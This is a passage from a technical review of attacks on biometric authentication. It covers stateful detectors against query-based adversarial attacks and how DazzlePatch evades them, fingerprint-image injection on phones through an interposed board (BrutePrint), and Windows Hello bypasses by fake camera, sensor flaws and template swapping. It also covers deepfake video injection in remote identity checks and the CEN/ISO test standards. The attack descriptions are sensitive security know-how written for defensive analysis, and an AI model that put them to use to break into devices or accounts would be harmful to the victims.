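Lee and colleagues propose a detector with two phases. The first uses a hash with secret randomness to find similar queries, so that attackers can't work out which changes will hide the similarity. Its threshold is low, which catches more attacks but also flags honest queries such as consecutive frames from a surveillance camera. The second phase examines soft labels, the probabilities the classifier gives for the flagged queries. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so these probabilities depend on each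 other over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such dependence in honest frames.

In their tests, the detector found up to 100% of the attacks, with false alarms in at most 6% of cases. An earlier detector found up to 97%, with false alarms in up to 42% of cases. The newer detector also withstood OARS. But a 6% false alarm rate is high for a busy service. If one query sequence in a thousand is an attack, a detector with this rate flags about 60 honest sequences for each attack it finds.

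### Claims of complete protection

The developers of three other recent detectors claimed that no OARS attack succeeded against their systems. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three under conditions that the developers had left out.

GWAD examines how each query differs from the one before, rather than the images themselves. It builds a histogram of the similarities between successive changes, and a classifier decides whether the pattern resembles an attack. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) links similar queries in a graph and flags a new query if its part of the graph looks suspicious. AdvQDet turns each image into a feature vector with an adapted version of CLIP, a widely used image model, and flags any query whose vector is too close to a stored one.

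Ali and colleagues used the Square attack and their own attack, DazzlePatch. DazzlePatch surrounds the part of the image it is working on with the border of a different photograph in every query, so that the queries look unrelated. It restores the original border at the end. The table shows the first run of each attack. An attack succeeded if it made the classifier give any wrong answer without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range.

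| Detector | Attack | Successful attacks | Queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Square | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | Square | 59.5% | 17% |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 34.5% | 2.6% |
| AdvQDet | Square | 14.0% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 21.0% | 41% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 11.0% | 56% |

AdvQDet resisted attack best, but attackers could start again with different random choices after the detector had cleared its memory. After ten runs, DazzlePatch succeeded against 39% of the images. Randomly cropping each query, which removes part of the misleading border, reduced this to 21.5%. When the attackers could make larger changes and run the attack 22 times, they succeeded 75.5% of the time without cropping and 49% with it.

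Attacks can succeed despite a high detection rate. In another test, QPA flagged 98% of queries from a simpler version of the Square attack, which still succeeded 32.5% of the time. The attackers could carry on after an alarm and learn from the few queries that got through. Suspending the sender at the first alarm, as a login system could, would have ended many of these attacks early, but every false alarm would then shut out an honest user.

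Those false alarms can be very common. On a collection of German traffic signs, AdvQDet wrongly flagged 100% of the images of one speed limit sign and 91% of those of another at a similarity threshold of 0.90. At 0.95 those rates fell to 33% and 32%, but the rate for a third speed limit sign was still 73%. Stop signs, which look less like other signs, had rates of 16% at 0.90 and 0.5% at 0.95.

### Honest logins also resemble each other

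The problem with traffic signs is likely to be worse in authentication, where honest queries are even more alike. Suppose two photographs of a user each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the stored template and differ from it in unrelated directions. Their similarity to each other is then $0.7^2 = 0.49$, far above the typical value of about 0 for two strangers. A detector that flags similarities above 0.3 would flag this user at nearly every login.

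When AdvQDet raises an alarm, it returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier query. This would cause further problems in a login system. A user whose first photograph failed could try again with a better one and still be rejected because of the earlier result. The system would also accept an attacker who had a near copy of an accepted photograph.

The second phase in Lee and colleagues' design also relies on an assumption that may not hold for a login. A refused user may move towards a window, take off their glasses and hold the phone straight, so that the score rises from one attempt to the next. A guided attacker's scores rise too, so the user and the attacker would be hard to tell apart with only three or four attempts.

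A login system could look for queries that are too similar to come from separate captures. Two photographs of the same face differ in lighting, pose and sensor noise, whereas an attacker who edits one image file may repeatedly send almost the same pixels. This test suits a raw-input interface that takes still images, but is less suitable for continuous checks because consecutive video frames can be nearly identical and device timings may repeat closely without any attack.

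Comparing queries across accounts seems more promising, because honest people rarely submit their face under many usernames. Suppose a service with an FMR of one in 10,000 compares each login with a recent sample from each of 10,000 other users. An honest user's face would match one of them on average, so a single match is weak evidence of an attack. If the comparisons were independent, ten or more matches would occur by chance in fewer than one login in a million. An insider who tried their own face on thousands of accounts would quickly exceed ten matches.

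Some faces match far more people than average, so the real false alarm rate would be higher. Twins or people with several accounts could also cause alarms. An attacker can avoid this detector by using a different stranger's photograph for each account. Nobody has reported a test of this approach on a login system, so its value is uncertain.

To be useful, stateful detection also has to raise an alarm before an ordinary attempt counter reaches its limit. AdvQDet's developers report that it raises its first alarm after about three queries, but QPA needs nearly 18 against the Square attack on one image collection, and GWAD works best with a history of 256 queries. A limit of five or ten failures would stop an attacker on the victim's account before QPA raised an alarm. The detectors could help more during the learning stage of the attack by Garcia and colleagues, which uses the attacker's own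 account. Some of those queries succeed and reset the failure count, so a counter may never reach its limit.

### Random vectors and prepared queries

Similarity detection is almost useless against independent random vectors, because two random vectors with 512 features are about as dissimilar as two strangers' faces once the coordinates are centred on zero. A one-class model can reject these vectors without a history of earlier queries.

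Random images are easier to recognise, but only if the detector compares feature vectors rather than pixels. Their pixels are unrelated, so a pixel hash like Blacklight's finds no similarity. After feature extraction, however, they all fall in the tiny cluster that Zhao and colleagues found, so the detector would notice the second random image. Training the classifier on random images is simpler and can also stop the first.

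Queries fixed in advance cause a similar problem. The hundred faces in the non-adaptive attack point in nearly unrelated directions, so they don't look like a series of altered copies. If someone submits them all under one username, an operator can instead flag the account for receiving many different faces. But an ordinary limit on failures would already stop this, since nearly all the faces fail.

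A commercial comparison service has no such limit, and its honest customers submit many different faces. The attack's calibration step compares every pair of the hundred faces, so each face appears in 99 comparisons. A service could look for this repetition, though a customer searching a photo collection for duplicates would produce the same pattern.

Stateful detection cannot stop an attack that needs only one query, such as a master face prepared on another model. Ali and colleagues note that its designers never intended it for such attacks. In their tests, the standard Square attack succeeded against AdvQDet for 4.5% of images, always on the first query.

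### Keeping biometric queries

A stateful detector needs a record of past queries, so in a login system it must store biometric data. AdvQDet estimates that 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes. Operators will probably worry more about privacy than disk space. Attacks on face-comparison services have shown that someone who obtains a feature vector can often reconstruct a recognisable face from it. The store would also include failed attempts by people who never enrolled, such as a child who picked up a parent's phone.

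A hash with a secret key reveals less than a feature vector. But the fingerprints are only useful if they show which samples are similar, so anyone who steals both the store and the key may be able to link a person's logins across accounts.

NIST permits a system to use login samples to update the template or, with explicit consent, for research. The system must erase the samples and any biometric data derived from them immediately afterwards. Storing fingerprints of past queries would probably conflict with this rule, which makes no exception for attack detection.

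Frequent deletion of the query record reduces the harm if it is stolen, but also lets patient attackers start again. QPA clears its graph every 24 hours. Its developers argue that an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold each day would need 333 days on average, or about 5,900 queries at 17.8 a day. Ali and colleagues reply that a persistent attacker with a better method or several accounts could use these resets to evade the detector.

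Keeping the record on the user's device avoids a central store, and NIST prefers local comparison. For sensors in its two stronger classes, Android requires identifiable biometric data, including feature vectors, to be encrypted whenever it leaves a protected environment. A detector inside that environment could compare attempts on the same phone, but it couldn't detect someone trying the same face on thousands of other accounts, which is the attack that a per-account limit misses.

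## Phone and laptop sensors

The defences so far let an attacker submit data and limit what the attacker gains from it. A phone or laptop can also refuse data that didn't come from its own sensor. This is easier for a device than a website because the manufacturer chooses the sensor, the processor and the wiring between them. But manufacturers have often left part of that path unprotected. In one test, eight of ten phones sent fingerprint images over an unencrypted wire. In another, two of three laptops had the intended protection for their fingerprint sensors switched off.

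### How a device can recognise its own sensor

The first step is to isolate the matcher in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the operating system can't read or alter. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) reports that Google has required Android phones to handle all fingerprint data in a TEE since Android 6, and that Apple uses a similar component called the Secure Enclave. Malware that takes over the operating system should therefore be unable to read the stored fingerprints or turn a rejection into an acceptance.

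Isolation can also remove the feature-vector interface. An app asks the device to authenticate the user and gets back a yes or no, or permission to use a key, but it cannot send the matcher a feature vector. This prevents an attacker from submitting random vectors, however large the classifier's AR is.

The matcher still has to get its images from outside, so the link from the sensor needs protection too. Encryption stops someone on the wire from reading an image, and authentication stops them from replacing it. In a typical design, the matcher sends the sensor a fresh random number $r$. The sensor returns the image with a tag

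$$t = \text{MAC}_k(r, \text{image}),$$

where MAC stands for message authentication code and $k$ is a secret key that only the sensor and the matcher know. The matcher computes the tag again and discards the image if the two differ. Without $k$, an attacker has a chance of $2^{-128}$ of guessing a 128-bit tag. Yesterday's recording fails as well, because its tag belongs to a different $r$.

The matcher must also confirm that the other holder of the key is a genuine sensor. A manufacturer can pair the sensor and matcher in the factory, or give the sensor a certificate, which is a signed statement of its identity that the matcher can check.

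### Ten phones opened at the back

Chen, at Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and He, at Zhejiang University, tested an attack on phones that have this protection in the matcher but not on the wire between the sensor and the processor. Their attacker has the phone for several hours, removes the rear cover and places a circuit board between the two components. The equipment costs about $15. The attacker knows nothing about the owner but has a collection of other people's fingerprints.

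| Phones | System | Sensor data encrypted | Images replaced on the wire | Attempts at unlocking the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi Mi 11 Ultra, Vivo X60 Pro, OnePlus 7 Pro, OnePlus 5T, OPPO Reno Ace, Samsung Galaxy S10+ | Android 8–11 | No | Yes | Unlimited |
| Huawei Mate30 Pro 5G, Huawei P40 | HarmonyOS 2 | No | Yes | Unlimited |
| iPhone SE, iPhone 7 | iOS 14 | Yes | No | 15 instead of 5 |

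The eight phones in the first two rows all ran the matcher in a TEE, but the researchers didn't need to break into it because they could change its input. The sensor data carried only a checksum, which detects accidental transmission errors, and anyone who knows the formula can compute a valid checksum for any image. On the two iPhones, encryption kept the researchers from reading or replacing the images.

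The phones did check whether an image looked genuine, but this is a poor substitute for checking where the image came from. Chen and He tested the check on the OnePlus 7 Pro with 1,000 fingerprints from a different kind of sensor, and the phone rejected all of them with an error, most likely from its liveness detection. The errors stopped once a neural network had converted the images to the style of the phone's own sensor. At the best setting, 71% of converted images of the enrolled finger unlocked the phone. Images from another phone of the same model worked every time.

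### Errors that did not count as failures

Controlling the wire would have helped an attacker little if the attempt limit had worked. At the highest false positive rate Android permits, one in 50,000, twenty images of strangers' fingers have only a 0.04% chance of success.

The attempt counters had two flaws. Phones take several images per attempt, so that one smudged image doesn't cause a rejection, and they count a failure only if the attempt ends in a mismatch. When a technical error ended the attempt, the six Android phones didn't count it, even if they had already compared some of the images. The second flaw was that the Xiaomi, the Vivo and both Huawei phones went on comparing fingerprints during a lockout, and differences in their behaviour revealed whether one had matched.

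The iPhones also failed to count some errors, but another safeguard, apparently a separate error counter, limited attempts to 15. Since the researchers couldn't inject images, each would have needed a finger or a physical fake.

With unlimited attempts, the FPR determines how long the attack takes. If the owner has enrolled $m$ fingers and the attacker submits $v$ images per second, the expected time is

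$$\frac{1}{m \cdot v \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Chen and He estimate that the slowest of the six Android phones to attack would take 50,000 seconds, or 13.9 hours, with one enrolled finger, one image per second and an FPR of one in 50,000. The fastest would take 2.9 hours. If the owner had enrolled as many fingers as the phone allows, the estimates fall to between 40 minutes and 2.8 hours. Most Android phones ask for the PIN after 72 hours without use, which is too late to stop these attacks.

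These times are calculated, as Chen and He ran the complete process only on the OnePlus 7 Pro and confirmed the parts separately on the other phones. The calculation also doesn't account for images that no longer match after conversion. If conversion eliminates the same share of false matches as genuine ones, an attack would take about 40% longer, still well within 72 hours.

Chen and He recommend encrypting the link and putting a separate limit on errors. On all eight phones, encryption would stop the attack that uses strangers' fingerprints. A limit on errors would stop it only on the four phones that had only the first flaw. The Xiaomi, the Vivo and both Huawei phones would still have the second flaw until the manufacturers stopped them from comparing fingerprints during a lockout. Both the link and the attempt limit need repair. Even with a working attempt limit, an attacker who has a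 picture of the owner's finger can inject it through an unrepaired link and doesn't have to make a fake. Repairing only the link would still let an attacker try an unlimited number of fake fingers.

Under the proposed limit on errors, a phone that has recorded too many errors unlocks only after an error-free attempt. The researchers say this doesn't affect the false rejection rate (FRR), though they report no test. An owner whose worn sensor often produces errors would presumably be refused more often.

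Each of the ten phones also kept a single count of failed fingerprint attempts for all its apps, so unlocking the screen reset the count for payment apps as well. Someone who already knew the screen passcode could keep guessing at an app's fingerprint check. Nine of the ten phones, including both iPhones, had at least one preinstalled payment or privacy app with this weakness. A separate count for each app would help, but encrypting the sensor link doesn't.

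### Windows Hello and the false camera

Windows Hello is Microsoft's login by face, fingerprint or PIN. *Windows Hello for Business* (2025), a post on Insinuator, the blog of the German security company ERNW, follows a face login through the business version. The camera sends images to a Windows service, which checks them for fakes and compares them with stored templates. A match releases a key protected by the computer's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The key signs the login request, and the company's server checks the signature without receiving the face images.

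An attacker can therefore target the camera images, the match result or the stored template. Between 2021 and 2025, three groups of researchers each successfully attacked a different one.

The first group, at the security company CyberArk, built a USB device that posed as a camera and sent an infrared image of the user (Tsarfati, 2023, *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*). Windows Hello checked only the infrared images, so it accepted the login even though the colour images showed a cartoon character. The attack was possible because a USB device declares its own make and model, and the USB standard gives the computer no way to verify them. The attacker needs the victim's computer and an infrared image of the victim's face. Tsarfati thought that an ordinary photograph could be converted into an infrared image, but did not test this.

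A July 2021 Microsoft update limits face login to trusted cameras. According to *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), Windows automatically trusts the camera a new user enrols with, and existing users had to enter their PIN once. Administrators can also block all external cameras for face login.

Tsarfati replied in August 2021 that an attacker could still imitate a trusted external camera. A list of trusted devices offers limited protection if a device can get on it by reporting a name that other devices can copy. Blocking external cameras prevents this attack but may leave desktop users without a camera for face login.

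### Three fingerprint sensors

In 2023, Microsoft asked the security company Blackwing Intelligence to test the three leading fingerprint sensors for laptops. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers bypassed the login on all three machines: a Dell Inspiron 15, a Lenovo ThinkPad T14 and a Microsoft Surface Pro X.

All three sensors compare fingerprints on their own chip, which keeps the images and templates away from Windows. The computer must therefore rely on the sensor's report that a finger matched. An attacker who can forge that report doesn't need an image that the matcher accepts, so neither a low FPR nor a small AR protects against this attack.

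Microsoft designed the Secure Device Connection Protocol (SDCP) to protect the link between sensor and computer. It is meant to prevent even a compromised operating system from using a login key when the user is absent. SC Media describes the weakness in each laptop. Microsoft's own Surface did not use SDCP. Lenovo had replaced it with its own encryption, whose key could be worked out from identifying details of the machine. Dell used SDCP only under Windows, and the researchers bypassed it through another operating system.

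The Blackwing researchers thought SDCP was well designed but concluded that manufacturers had misunderstood some of its objectives. They added that it covers only a narrow part of what a sensor does. They urged manufacturers to enable SDCP and have an outside auditor check the implementation. A sample of three laptops is too small to show how common such mistakes are, though the sensors were widely used models.

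### Stored templates

The ERNW researchers attacked the stored templates in 2025, in a project for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. A follow-up post by Insinuator, also titled *Windows Hello for Business*, explains that Windows encrypts the template database with a key that the computer can derive without the user's help. Anyone with administrator rights on the computer can therefore decrypt and change the templates. Windows also stores a hash to reveal tampering, but the administrator can replace that too.

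In their demonstration, the researchers swapped the identities attached to two users' templates. The local administrator's face then opened the other user's company account. TechSpot reports that at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, they inserted a template they had made on a different laptop. In both cases the matcher compared the faces correctly, but against the wrong person's template.

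The attack requires administrator rights, which already give control of the computer. But an administrator of one laptop isn't normally entitled to log in to the company's servers as somebody else. Protecting the templates alone wouldn't prevent such logins. In 2024, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed that a local administrator could decrypt the data that protects a user's login key and use the key directly.

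ERNW also considered whether the TPM could protect the templates. The chip has little memory, though it could hold a key that encrypts them. But the computer must read the templates before it has identified the user, so an attacker who controls the computer could read them in the same way. A PIN avoids this problem because the user supplies a secret that the computer doesn't store. Biometric cryptosystems try to derive such a secret from the face or finger, but adopting them would require a major redesign of Windows Hello.

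ERNW reported the finding to Microsoft but did not expect the company to change the ordinary version, because it had left similar problems unresolved and already offered a stronger mode, Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS).

### Enhanced Sign-in Security

ESS moves the face matcher into a part of memory that the rest of Windows can't access. Microsoft says a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, enforces this separation. The camera writes its images directly into the protected memory, and the matcher encrypts the templates with keys available only there.

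For fingerprints, ESS accepts only sensors that do the matching themselves and have a certificate issued by Microsoft. Windows checks the certificate from inside the protected memory, then sets up a secure session with the sensor. After a match, the protected software authorises use of the login key over a secure channel to the TPM.

This design addresses all three attacks. Microsoft says ESS, when switched on, protects against the false camera, and ERNW recommends ESS as the remedy for the problem it found. CyberArk found in preliminary tests that ESS reduced the exposure, but only for users with suitable cameras. For fingerprints, the certificate and the secure session protect the link that the Blackwing researchers attacked. However, SDCP's design was also sound, so each manufacturer's implementation of ESS needs its own test.

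### Where to compute the features

Windows Hello and the phones compute and compare the features on the device. A service that compares them on a server has to choose whether to extract them on the device or the server. An hour of continuous checking at one photograph per second would send about 39 megabytes of images or 1.8 megabytes of vectors, using the sizes in the example from Zhao and colleagues (10.8 kilobytes per image and 512 bytes per vector). Many continuous systems base each decision on the average of several vectors, and a device that averages ten before sending reduces the total to about 0.2 megabytes.

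The saving is smaller if the service compresses its images. The 512 bytes are also based on one byte per feature, and ordinary four-byte numbers would take four times as much space.

Extracting features on the device also protects privacy, but the protection is limited for faces, because Rahimi and colleagues could turn recovered vectors back into faces. The gain is probably larger for touch, where 27 numbers replace the full trace of a swipe.

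The server can't tell whether an extractor produced the vector or an attacker made it up. Running the extractor in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that signs each vector reduces this risk, because the server can then reject unsigned vectors and the attacker has to work with raw inputs. In the 2020 experiment, that would have lowered the acceptance rate from 78% to 2% for faces with a random forest, but only from 49% to 45% for touch with a linear SVM. The signature also doesn't protect the link between the sensor and the TEE. On a phone where that link is open, an attacker could inject a fingerprint and the TEE would sign its vector.

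A server that runs the extractor itself never accepts vectors from outside. It can examine the full image for signs of manipulation, and the operator can improve the extractor without updating every phone. But the service has to transmit and protect everyone's raw biometric data, and the server still can't verify that the image came from a camera.

NIST's login rules address this last point when a central server does the comparison. They call for an authenticated protected channel between the server and the sensor, or a device whose sensor resists replacement. They also call for the verifier to establish that the sensor is genuine, for example by authenticating it or checking signed information about the device. An ordinary encrypted connection from an app can't establish this, because it protects a false image just as well as a real one.

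If the comparison happens on the device too, the server receives only a signature. This exposes the least biometric data and leaves no network interface that accepts images or vectors, but the server depends entirely on the device's matching. In the ERNW demonstration, the server received a valid signature for a user whose template belonged to someone else.

### What users give up

When Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) is on, Windows ignores any biometric sensor that doesn't support it. External cameras still work in video calls but not for login. The University of Michigan enforces ESS on all the computers it manages, so it explains this to staff in *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello*. People who work at a separate monitor with their laptop closed can't use its built-in camera, so they have to enter a PIN or use a fingerprint reader.

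Users can also switch ESS off, if their organisation allows it. Microsoft's *Using third-party fingerprint readers and cameras with Windows Hello* tells them to do this when they want to log in with an unsupported external device. The setting applies to the whole computer, so one person who switches ESS off to use a webcam can lower the protection for everyone on it, including those who log in with the built-in sensor.

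Digital Citizen reports that an optional update for Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2 lets ESS work with compatible external fingerprint readers, though many existing USB readers won't qualify. ESS still doesn't support external cameras. Windows Central suggests that fingerprint readers were supported first because they can do the matching inside certified hardware, whereas face login depends on the computer's own protected memory.

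Older computers often can't use ESS because it needs a TPM 2.0 chip, suitable firmware and a compatible sensor. Face login also requires particular chipsets and infrared cameras. Even on a suitable computer, switching to ESS deletes existing fingerprint and face enrolments, along with credentials such as passkeys, so every user has to enrol again.

A device that accepts only a known sensor can be harder to repair. If the manufacturer pairs each sensor with one processor, a repairer who replaces a broken sensor must also pair the new one. A repairer without the manufacturer's tools may return a working phone that no longer accepts fingerprints. Certificates are more flexible because the matcher can accept any replacement sensor that has a valid certificate.

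Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of newer computers with hardware for AI tasks, have ESS switched on by default, but some have no built-in sensor that supports it. Where Windows lists ESS as "pending set up", the first sensor a user enrols determines whether ESS is on. An administrator therefore can't tell from the model name whether ESS is on and should check each machine's Windows event log, which records whether each biometric sensor is running in the protected mode.

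## Remote identity checks and injected video

A bank that opens accounts online can't insist on a certified camera, because applicants use whatever phone or laptop they own. In a typical remote identity check, the applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie or a short video. The service examines the document and compares the applicant's face with the portrait on it. Some services also have a human operator watch live or review the recording.

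Earlier attackers mostly searched for an input that the matcher would wrongly accept. In a remote identity check, the attacker usually already has a photo of the right face, because it is printed on the stolen document. A more accurate matcher doesn't help, and may accept a good deepfake (an artificial video of a real person) more reliably than a poor matcher would. The service has to establish that a camera recorded the face during this session, and the only equipment it can use may belong to the attacker.

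### The applicant's device as a raw-input interface

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of a planned international standard, divides injection methods into two groups. In the first, the attacker supplies a false camera, which can be a virtual camera (a program that a computer treats as a webcam), a hardware device, or an emulator that makes a computer appear to be a phone. In the second, the attacker leaves the real camera in place and replaces its images on their way to the service, for example by altering the app. In both cases, the service computes features from image data that the attacker chose, so the applicant's device has become a raw-input interface.

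On a computer, injecting video takes only ordinary software. Phones are harder to manipulate, because the attacker generally has to remove the operating system's restrictions and know how to take an app apart. For some phone models, though, modified operating systems with a virtual camera are available online.

An injected video needn't contain the traces of a mask, print or screen that presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for. A genuine recording of the victim, perhaps from an old video call, even shows a living person. Kévin Carta, director of CLR Labs, argued in a 2024 talk that PAD now detects screens so well that attackers have a reason to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*.

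It is hard to tell how common these attacks are because the published counts come from companies that sell detection. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites an industry forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028. Attack totals are also hard to interpret because one fraudster's script can produce thousands of attempts.

### Attestation and signed capture

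Device and app attestation lets a service use the phone's protected hardware to check the software that sends the video. The manufacturer gives the hardware a secret key and certifies it. When a session starts, the service sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it together with a report on which operating system is running and which app made the request. The service can then reject a phone with an altered operating system or app.

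An emulator has no certified key, so it can't produce a valid report. But the report covers only the software, and a phone with an undiscovered flaw may report no problem while an attacker controls it. The report also doesn't cover the wire between the camera and the processor, which may be as unprotected as the fingerprint links that Chen and He found.

In signed capture, the camera, or a trusted execution environment (TEE) connected to it, signs each image together with a random number from the service. A valid signature shows that a certified device signed the image after the session began and that nobody has changed it since. But if the app signs the image after receiving it from the operating system, it will also sign an injected image.

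The 2025 draft does not resolve this difficulty. It requires cryptographic protection for the whole channel between the capture device and the biometric system, but also states that an application cannot verify that its data comes from the trusted capture device.

The service has even less to work with in a browser, where a web page can get the camera's name and images but can't inspect the computer. To detect a virtual camera, the service can look for known product names, or for settings and timing that a real camera wouldn't produce. Any of these signs is good evidence that the images didn't come straight from a lens, but their absence shows little, since an attacker can change the name. Using a virtual camera doesn't prove fraud, because many people use one to blur their background in video calls.

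A phone app has more data to check. It can read raw images before the phone processes them, and it can compare movement in the video with readings from the phone's motion sensor. An attacker who controls the phone may be able to forge both the images and the motion readings, but then has to make them match.

### Random challenges during capture

A challenge requires the video to show something that an old recording is unlikely to contain. In an active challenge, the applicant turns their head or reads out a word. In a passive one, the device changes the camera's focus or the colour of the light from the screen, and the service checks the video for the effect.

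Suppose the service chooses among $N$ equally likely sequences of actions, and the attacker has prepared videos for $v$ of them. The chance that one of the videos fits is $v/N$. If the only choice is between left-then-right and right-then-left, a single video fits half the sessions. The 2025 draft suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. A service that picks four different actions out of six and asks for them in a random order has $6 \cdot 5 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 = 360$ possible sequences.

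An attacker with a video of one sequence can abandon every session that asks for a different one, and will get a session that asks for the right sequence after 360 sessions on average. To stop this, the service has to count abandoned sessions as failures. The applicant often has no account yet, so the service has to attach the count to something else, such as the document number or the device.

An attacker who can splice clips together during the session needs only six clips, one for each action, however many orders are possible. The service can make splicing harder by revealing one action at a time and allowing only a few seconds for each. The draft also requires that the server choose the order and that the connection keep it secret until the applicant needs it.

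None of this stops a live deepfake, in which software lays the victim's face over the attacker's own and follows every movement. A challenge helps against a live deepfake only if it makes the software produce visible errors, such as when a hand passes in front of the face. ISO/IEC expects live fakes to have more visible defects than prepared ones. Random challenges therefore push attackers towards fakes that are easier to detect, but this advantage will probably shrink as the software improves.

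An operator who asks unexpected questions makes the attacker's task harder still. But in one common design, the operator sees only sessions with a low automatic score. A convincing fake scores well and never reaches the operator, so the service should also send a random sample of high-scoring sessions for review.

### The European test

The European standards body CEN approved CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in October 2024. It is a technical specification for provisional use, initially valid for three years. After two years, CEN asks its national members whether to turn it into a full European Standard.

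The specification covers attacks that replace a biometric sample after capture and before feature extraction. It applies to faces, voices and other biometrics, both at enrolment and at later checks. It excludes fakes shown to the camera and attacks at other points in the system, so a product could pass with an open feature-vector interface. It also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, so a pass doesn't establish that a product's signed capture is sound.

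CEN defines an attack type as a combination of an injection method and a kind of injected sample, which can be a real recording, an altered one or a wholly artificial one. The same deepfake sent through a virtual camera and through an altered app therefore counts as two attack types.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (July 2024), the proposal that opened the international project, has almost the same chapters as the European text CEN published in November. It has three levels and gives the test procedure in full, but some of its numbers may differ from CEN's because it is the earlier document.

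| Level | Kinds of injected sample | Injection methods | Effort | Strongest attacks the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Basic | None | None | Developer's self-assessment, or 2–3 days at a laboratory | Basic |
| 2, Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days | Moderate |
| 3, High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days | High |

At Level 1, the developer only declares that the product meets the technical requirements, and nobody tests it with injection attacks. At the other two levels, the laboratory starts from a list of threats the product should withstand, but it also has to try attacks that aren't on the list. It tries the simplest samples first. An attack counts as a vulnerability once it has succeeded and the laboratory has reproduced it.

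If the laboratory finds no way to inject data in the time allowed, it doesn't have to produce any fakes. A product can therefore pass on its camera checks alone, with its deepfake detector untested. Someone who later gets past those checks would be the first to test the detector.

The laboratory rates each successful attack by adding up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data and the degree of supervision. It scores each factor twice, once for working out the attack and once for repeating it. A total below 10 gets no rating. Totals from 10 to 19 are Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate, and 40 or more High.

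Suppose an expert needs three weeks to alter a phone app (6 points for time and 5 for expertise), and a competent person can then repeat the attack within a day (3 and 2). The product isn't on sale to individuals (2), and the attack has to be adapted to each bank's settings (2). The total of 20 makes this an Enhanced Basic attack. A photograph of the victim's face adds no points because it is easy to find, but an iris image that requires the victim's cooperation would add 8 points in each phase.

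If somebody then publishes a tool that lets a layperson prepare the attack within a day, the time and expertise points fall from 16 to 4, and the total drops to 8. The attack no longer has any rating, although the product has not changed. ISO/IEC acknowledges that ratings can change over time, so a buyer should check the date of a pass as well as its level.

To pass, a product must resist every attack rated at or below its level. If a High attack succeeds in a Substantial evaluation, the product can still pass, and the laboratory records the attack as a residual risk. The product must also refuse genuine users no more often than its developer has stated, with a recommended ceiling of 15%. The laboratory measures the refusal rate in at least 300 genuine transactions.

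The procedure doesn't produce an acceptance rate for attacks. ISO/IEC reasons that a laboratory doesn't need many injections to find out whether a kind of fake works reproducibly, which is true of attacks that usually work. But if a fake gets through 1% of the time and the laboratory injects it 20 times, the laboratory has an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed. A fraud ring that makes 300 attempts with the same fake would open three accounts on average.

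Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the test laboratory iBeta began offering tests up to Level 3 in June 2026. Buyers still have few independent results for comparing products, partly because the developer decides whether to publish the laboratory's report. In ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*, the Gartner analyst Akif Khan says vendors had been difficult to compare without a standard. A shared pass mark makes comparison easier, but two products that both pass can reject very different numbers of honest applicants.

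### The international standard and NIST's rules

The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, builds on the European specification and was still a working draft in June 2026. A joint working group of biometrics and information security experts circulated the first working draft in April 2025 and took comments until that June. The draft keeps the three levels, the points and the 15% ceiling, and adds worked scenarios for remote identity checks.

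The original proposal scheduled publication for July 2027, and iBeta also expected 2027. Allgrove, of the test laboratory Ingenium, was less optimistic in February 2026, predicting in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved* that the standard would need almost two more years to mature. In the meantime, the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, has added injection requirements to its own biometric certification.

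A separate ISO/IEC project will define how to measure the performance of deepfake detectors. It could supply the error rates that the injection test lacks, but it does not cover the security of the system around the detector.

By contrast, the identity-proofing volume of NIST's 2025 guidelines in the US, SP 800-63A-4, defines three levels of assurance. The first two allow remote checks with no staff present. The third requires an on-site session with a trained agent, so the organisation can again control the sensor. The mandatory part of the volume includes rules on preventing digital injection and detecting forged media.

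NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, an advisory chapter of the same volume, recommends that services counter injected video by combining active and passive PAD, authenticating the sensor, protecting the channel between device and server, and examining incoming files for signs of forgery. For this threat, the chapter also refers to the rules on confirmation codes. A code sent to an address the service has already validated is useful because it doesn't depend on the camera.

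The chapter's measures address forged media whether or not an AI system produced them. In March 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, turned the volume into criteria that an assessor can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. A careful buyer would ask for both an assessment and a laboratory test, because an assessor confirms that a service has the required controls, while a laboratory tries to get past them.

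### Attacks on the detector

A deepfake detector is a classifier that labels an image or video "genuine" or "fake", based on what it learned from the fakes its developer had. Like a login classifier, it can give either label to inputs unlike its training data. Injection makes the detector easier to attack because the attacker chooses the exact pixels it receives. If the attacker had to hold a printed picture up to a camera, the printing and the lens would blur many fine alterations.

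Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, classify attackers by what they know. Their survey covers face matchers, but the categories also suit detectors. A white-box attacker has the model and can calculate which small pixel changes will make it err. A black-box attacker lacks the model, so he builds the fake against a different one and hopes it also fools the target. An attacker between these two has had the model for a while and can train a generator on it, then produce fakes without it.

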